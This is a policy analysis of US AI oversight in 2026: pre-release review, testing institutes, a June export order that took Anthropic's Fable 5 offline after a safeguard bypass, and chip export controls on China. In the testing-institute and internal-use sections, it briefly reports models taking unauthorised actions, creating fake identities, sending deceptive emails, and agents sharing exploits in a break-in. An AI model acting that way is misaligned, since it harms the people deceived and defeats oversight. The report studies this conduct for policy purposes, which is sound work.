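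Both cases are good evidence of how officials use informal pressure, but because they predate the August framework, they are weak evidence of how it operates. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that the order puts in place what a mandatory system would need, above all a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That seems right, and having those parts in place would make a later move to compulsory review much faster.

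### The testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, was testing frontier models before the order existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

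The June order gave the main decision to the NSA and left the Commerce Department in a consulting role. This probably affects what reviewers look for, because an intelligence agency has the expertise to judge hacking skill and an interest in doing so, but less reason to look for other faults. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

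The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American one. In its July tests, Nolan reports, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The testers had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers. But the tests did reveal a kind of misconduct that a score for hacking skill could miss. Because such testing carries its own risks, the institute is now building tighter network controls.

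British access has become less certain since September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had already reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

### Proposals for who could block a model

The proposals before Congress and those that companies and think tanks have sent it differ most on who could stop a release and what they would have to prove.

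| Proposal | Who would test | Who could block a release | On what proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | Nobody | None needed |
| OpenAI's policy blueprint (June) | CAISI, with mandatory tests | Nobody | None needed |
| Anthropic's leaked bill (October) | Evaluators without a licence | The government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |
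| Center for American Progress (after the August framework) | Left to Congress | The president, temporarily | Left to Congress, with disclosure and court review |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Under it, auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate, but the company wouldn't have to follow their advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer, for *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that the final bill would require companies to follow it. That change would give private auditors considerable power over releases. In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, which is the main reason safety groups are split over it.

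Trahan has since co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in civilian hands. The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest in letting federal authorities halt models.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause overriding some state laws. A government that had to prove "imminent" catastrophic risk before a model's release would probably block very few models, because the evidence at that stage consists of test results and nobody has yet suffered harm. The Center for American Progress would let the president act quickly and leave the courts to review the decision. That protects the public better if the danger is real, but by the time a developer won its case, a newer model could have made the blocked one obsolete.

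### What a 30-day wait costs

The loss from a 30-day review depends on how often developers replace their models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and had released Mythos 5 by mid-June, a gap of about two months. The table counts the review as one month and compares two kinds of loss. In the first, the developer's next model still arrives on schedule, so the current one is on sale for a month less. In the second, work on the next model stops during the review, so each model takes a month longer and progress slows.

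| Months between models | Share of time on sale lost | Slowdown if development stops during review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 17% | 14% |

The last column is close to a worst case, because the order does not make developers stop training their next models. If development continues and every release is delayed by a month, the public gets each model a month later, but the gaps between releases stay the same and capabilities grow as fast as before. The 90-day period in the May draft would have put customers a full generation behind any developer that replaced its models every three months.

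The wait could still slow development indirectly. A company that depends on sales to pay for computing power might have to postpone its next training run, and fixing faults that reviewers find would take researchers' time. GPT-5.6's thirteen-day delay seems too short for either effect to be large.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow US innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The warning about sales is more persuasive than the one about innovation. If China was seven to eight months behind in May, a month's wait before release would reduce the American lead in available products by about an eighth, without reducing the lead in what American companies can build.

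### Why internal use continues

The order's 30-day window applies only when a developer plans to release a model to outsiders, so using a new model internally to write code or run experiments doesn't trigger the review. The policy analyst Dave Kasten pointed out in Transformer that Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

That gap matters for safety as well as speed. In a talk that Nolan describes, OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when AI agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving one another notes and sharing partial exploits. A review of launch-ready models would come too late to catch such behaviour.

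The August framework may narrow the gap. According to Axios, it would require models to be stored in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Nolan interprets this as restricting a company's own staff from using the model. If so, the review would directly slow research that relies on the newest model, and the losses would move towards the last column of the table. But the rule might apply only to the copy that the government is testing, and the company's researchers could then carry on as before.

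The difference between delaying outside release and delaying internal use would grow as AI does more of the research. At AIR-10, with research running ten times as fast as today, a developer with full internal use during a 30-day wait would complete about 300 days' worth of research at today's speed before anyone outside could use the model. Barring the company's staff from using the model for the same 30 days would prevent nearly all of that progress.

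## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Ten days after President Trump signed the order creating the voluntary review, which delays models before release, the Commerce Department used export law against two models that people were already using. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to defend their systems. Fable 5 went to the general public, with filters meant to stop people from using it to hack.

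### How the shutdown happened

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to report that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without describing it.

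The formal order, an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

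The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m., Americans had lost access to Fable 5, three days after its release. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) briefly notes that switching everyone off may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make American customers feel the order's effects, but checking so many users' nationality within hours looks impractical.

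### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

Officials gave several reasons for the ban, and each implied that it would end at a different point. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That risk has no obvious end date. An administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Tom's Hardware reports that he wanted the restriction lifted once the company had patched the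 flaw. A patch could have taken only days.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find unaided. It said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt every new frontier release. In Anthropic's later tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 did find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

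The government's case is stronger than this suggests. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills, so even a small gap in them would matter if someone could widen it. Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June the company described only the discovery of minor flaws, and on 30 June it added that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. These tests are Anthropic's own, but they are fairly good evidence that this particular bypass gave attackers nothing new. Officials didn't have those results on 12 June, which would justify a short pause for testing. A ban that extended to friendly governments but applied to only one company is harder to defend. An official told Axios that rival models fell below the bar Mythos had set, but Anthropic's evidence indicates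 that everything in Amazon's report fell below it too.

Some observers suspected the order was revenge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). That theory fits the events only partly, because the alarm came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. However, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes Amazon as a competitor too, and objects that nobody independent checked its report before the government acted. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If that's right, officials reversed themselves within three days.

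### Two legal grounds and a new kind of export

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The second, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

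Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But a rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a ban that covers Canadians and Germans, and the firm knows of no precedent for a ban that applies worldwide. Earlier is-informed letters about chips usually dealt with specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

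The order also assumed that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

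To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule under which merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that rivals can distill a model by sending it vast numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that, by the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a release.

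Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of the models' answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use hacking tools already covered by the rules. That theory would support filtering dangerous answers more readily than banning all foreign use. The law is clearest for model weights, which almost no customer sees. The government's argument was therefore weakest for cutting off ordinary users, who lost the most, and strongest for restricting a few Anthropic employees.

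### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to have the order vacated. Rasser explains that Legion relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight. The Supreme Court had used the doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

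Legion dropped the case after access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because the case was dropped, the court never decided whether remote access is an export, and the department can still use that theory. Short bans are hard to challenge because the government may lift them before a judge rules.

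On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The members asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would end the ban, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

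Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that "is-informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but it didn't answer the lawmakers' question about the process for emerging technologies, which is a separate requirement. Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

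One Democrat asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the pathway in the president's June order. His remark is the clearest official sign that a developer that skips the voluntary review risks an export ban.

### How Anthropic regained access

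Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

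Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

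These promises may outlast the dispute over one bypass. By Anthropic's account, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter probably removed little risk, and the order mainly gave the government more influence over Anthropic's next releases. Bove's description of the outcome as a return to the status quo isn't quite right for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for further Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, after the legal restriction ended.

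### Deployment stopped, but development probably didn't

| Who lost access | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| The public, to Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July |
| Approved US organisations, to Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June or soon after |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, to Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, to Fable 5 | 12 June | 30 June |

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users still had AI and lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over Opus 4.8. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the models into their operations had to stop mid-task, and that customers of the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability. Few companies can have come to depend so heavily on a model within three days of its release, so a similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would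 do far more damage.

The shutdown was shorter than the 30 days the government may take for a voluntary review, but it was probably more disruptive per day because it began without warning and customers couldn't plan for its end. Rasser argues that companies can estimate the cost of a scheduled review in advance, but not the cost of an emergency order. He proposes an independent agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, order a temporary fix and publish its reasons within 30 days.

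There is much less evidence that the order affected development. It did not restrict training, and Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models. Its foreign staff could not, and Rozenshtein warned that such restrictions might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Technical staff also met officials almost every day. Nobody has published figures on the lost research time, but a rough upper limit is two weeks, which assumes that all of Anthropic's research stopped until its foreign staff regained Mythos 5. The real loss was surely smaller, and even two weeks is short compared with a US lead over China of seven to eight months. The order probably did more to shift Anthropic's work towards safeguards and government testing than to slow it.

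Competitors gained less than they might have. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline, but at the government's request it limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. CEPA, a think tank, argues that European and Asian customers now want more predictable suppliers and can find them among Chinese developers of open models, which no government can suddenly switch off. That seems plausible in the long term, but eighteen days is too short to test it because companies usually take longer than that to replace a supplier.

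The case shows that a single letter can take a model away from users worldwide in under five hours. It's a poor guide to how a six-month ban would affect a developer's income and therefore its next model. It also doesn't show that every developer would give way so quickly. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed it.

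### How allied states reacted

The order reached US allies just before the G7 summit in Evian, France, which began on 15 June. President Emmanuel Macron made what Newsday (2026) calls a forceful plea to the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced US models, according to Stargardter (2026) in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The European Commission accepted that powerful AI might justify restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners, Euronews (2026) reports. The first trusted partners Lutnick approved, nine days after the summit, were US-based companies and federal agencies, Bove reports.

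Other politicians concluded that their countries needed AI of their own. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy", according to The Edge Singapore. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. He had already proposed that middle powers such as Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea share computing resources. Brookings counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to give a country control over the AI it uses. Governments had begun many of these before June, so the ban strengthened an existing trend.

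Woodward and Rogoyski think full independence is unrealistic for almost all of these countries. They expect training a frontier model to cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and they cite an index in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds data centres to escape US cloud companies often still depends on US chips. The United Arab Emirates got closer to the frontier through a partnership with Washington, but accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

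They recommend a cheaper kind of sovereignty, in which a state runs open models for its government and essential services on computers it controls. This would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The state should store the weights itself, use at least two outside suppliers, and regularly practise moving security-critical work from the suppliers' models to its open ones. Another order like June's would then leave it with weaker AI rather than none. The fallback has limits, because Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run that model, and the best closed models are still clearly better at cyber tasks. Defenders would also lose the best tools, while attackers kept whatever they could get from open models or through ordinary commercial accounts.

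Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and that the June order may prove an aberration, but they argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Britain's experience since then gives them some support. The country is spending £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and has one of the world's leading AI testing institutes, but it can't buy guaranteed access to American models. The White House didn't need an export order in September when it asked developers to hold new models back from that institute.

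## Chip export controls and the rival's rate of progress

The June order cut users off from finished models, but access returned within three weeks. Chip controls act earlier and more slowly, by limiting the compute a rival country's developers have for building models. The United States has used them against China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on their effects.

### From fewer chips to slower research

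A developer needs chips to train models, run experiments that show how to train them better, and serve customers. If its chips are slower than a competitor's, it can buy more of them, wait longer, or train smaller models.

A Huawei system illustrates the first option. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a machine that links 384 Huawei chips, each about a third as fast as the Nvidia chips in a comparable 72-chip system. With more than five times as many chips, the Huawei machine is almost twice as fast overall, but it draws 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per calculation.

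Suppose a US developer trains a model on 30,000 fast chips for 90 days. Each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A Chinese developer wants to train the same model on chips that are a third as fast and use 2.5 times as much energy per calculation.

| Approach | Chips | Days | Power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips | 30,000 | 90 | 60 MW | 130 GWh |
| Slow chips, same time | 90,000 | 90 | 150 MW | 324 GWh |
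| Slow chips, same number | 30,000 | 270 | 50 MW | 324 GWh |
| Slow chips, some of each | 45,000 | 180 | 75 MW | 324 GWh |

The extra electricity would cost around $16 million at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small change for a frontier developer. The chips needn't be ruinous either. If a slow chip costs half as much as a fast one, 90,000 slow chips cost 50 per cent more than 30,000 fast ones. The real difficulty is finding 90,000 of them. (In practice the developer would need more than that, because larger clusters spend more time moving data between chips. If that cut efficiency by a fifth, the number would rise to 112,500.)

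A developer that can't get more chips has to give up most of its experiments. After a 90-day training run, the US developer has 275 days of the year left on its cluster. After a 270-day run, the Chinese developer has 95 days left at a third of the speed, equivalent to 32 days on fast chips. It has trained the same model but has almost nine-tenths less capacity than the US developer for everything else, including serving customers. Most developers would train a smaller model instead.

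### US policy since October 2022

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its restricted chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, the Commerce Department restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the processing speed of its best chip at the time but very fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how many of each chip China bought and converts the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing speed.

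| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China until | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The first rule did little to limit raw processing speed, since the H800 calculates as fast as the H100. Being limited to the H20 was a real restriction on training, but much less of one on serving users, which depends heavily on memory speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving users.

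The 2023 rules also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, a list of restricted buyers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg warned that foundries anywhere in the world would need a licence to supply these companies. In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data.

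President Trump has both tightened and relaxed chip export controls in his second term. His administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In May 2025, it said it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

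In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for selling H200 chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China is no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It must also confirm that no military user will get the chips. The cap on computing power is loose for a policy meant to keep China well behind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 that month for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such sales, as Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports.

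In November, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast published the licence records for chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Defense Department alleges are both Chinese military companies. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how many of the approved chips arrived. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

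If all the approved chips were H200s and reached their buyers, they would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost exactly what Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce in 2026. Some of the approvals are for AMD chips, so the total could be lower, but the licences still cover enough chips to undo much of what the controls achieve.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

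ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Only about a sixth of that came from legal purchases of foreign chips.

| Source | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
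| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The smuggling estimate is uncertain. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot, in which executives of the server maker Supermicro allegedly planned to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a higher total of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also finds a suspicious mismatch in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

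Huawei prepared for the controls by stockpiling foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that it bought about $500 million worth of processor wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo, and amassed 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, mostly from Samsung. After the United States restricted the memory, some of it still reached China weakly soldered to cheap processors, which made it easy to remove. Huawei's chips have therefore depended a good deal on foreign parts, and some of those counted as domestic in the table were made by getting around the controls.

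Renting was simpler because for years it was mostly legal. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could use them over the internet in a data centre in Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such long distances. That seems wrong to me, since the chips that have to exchange data constantly during training sit in the same data centre, and the developer mostly sends instructions and collects results. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

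Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may have gone further and bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, the bureau issued guidance that the licence requirement introduced in 2023 applies to a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they are, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains.

Renting compute became harder for Chinese companies on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over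 linked sites. To rent the amount of compute ChinaTalk estimates, Chinese companies would need nearly 1,400 unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold.

The rule controls the shipment of chips to the data centre, so the government doesn't have to argue, as it did in June, that remote use is itself an export. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

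It is unclear whether officials will enforce the rule. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, although the Commerce Department issued it. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites reports that Commerce had delayed action for a year because Secretary Howard Lutnick feared more trade tension with China. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to funnel chips into China. Since it took a scandal to produce the rule, officials might drop it in the next trade negotiation.

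### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI, which gives the most detailed estimate of China's own production, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 per cent.

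Controls on tools and components explain much of this. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. For now, memory is even scarcer. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and most of the others rely on high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled, smuggled or newly made in China. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

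Beijing has responded to the controls by pushing companies towards domestic chips and, since 2023, by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Huawei links more chips together, as in the system described above. Chinese researchers are also using AI to make better use of their hardware. *Import AI 482*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes AscendGYM, a Chinese test of how well AI models can speed up the low-level programs that run on Huawei's chips. The best models were American, so access to US models could partly make up for missing US chips.

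Huawei has gained market share quickly. It reached 28 per cent of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's share fell to 34 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips into China in those six months, down 44 per cent on a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to IDC data in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These shares count chips rather than computing power, so they make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is.

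China is also short of very large clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts its capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five US cloud companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone has about a quarter. It puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's figure for all of China.

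### How far Chinese models are behind

On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, a difference Epoch AI describes as similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so the two figures together suggest that the gap between Chinese and US models has narrowed, though the first compares countries and the second compares open and closed models.

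The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in hacking ability, where the gap between open and closed models shrank this year (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). The July assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes, which used two tests, shows how much of the gap remained. In the first, ExploitBench, a model gets 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and tries to turn each into a working attack. The second is the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The table draws on UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and, for the US ExploitBench score, on ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3.

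| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It completed one attempt in ten, but this shows only that it can break into small, poorly defended systems, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a route to the end that was put there deliberately. The testers also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than usual and based their overall rating of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

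Kimi K3 looks much closer to the frontier on general benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, in results published by its developer, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The developer chose which results to publish, which probably explains some of the difference. The Decoder suggests distillation as another explanation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers could do well on familiar kinds of questions and still fail at long, unusual tasks.

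FrontierML, which tests how well a model can spend a small budget on training other models, may be the most informative comparison for the pace of AI development. Clark reports that, with $200 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 improved the average score by 58.8 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by 29.6. A human researcher improved it by 66.1. If AI does a growing share of AI research, a gap in this skill could widen the other gaps.

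### Whether the controls buy a lead

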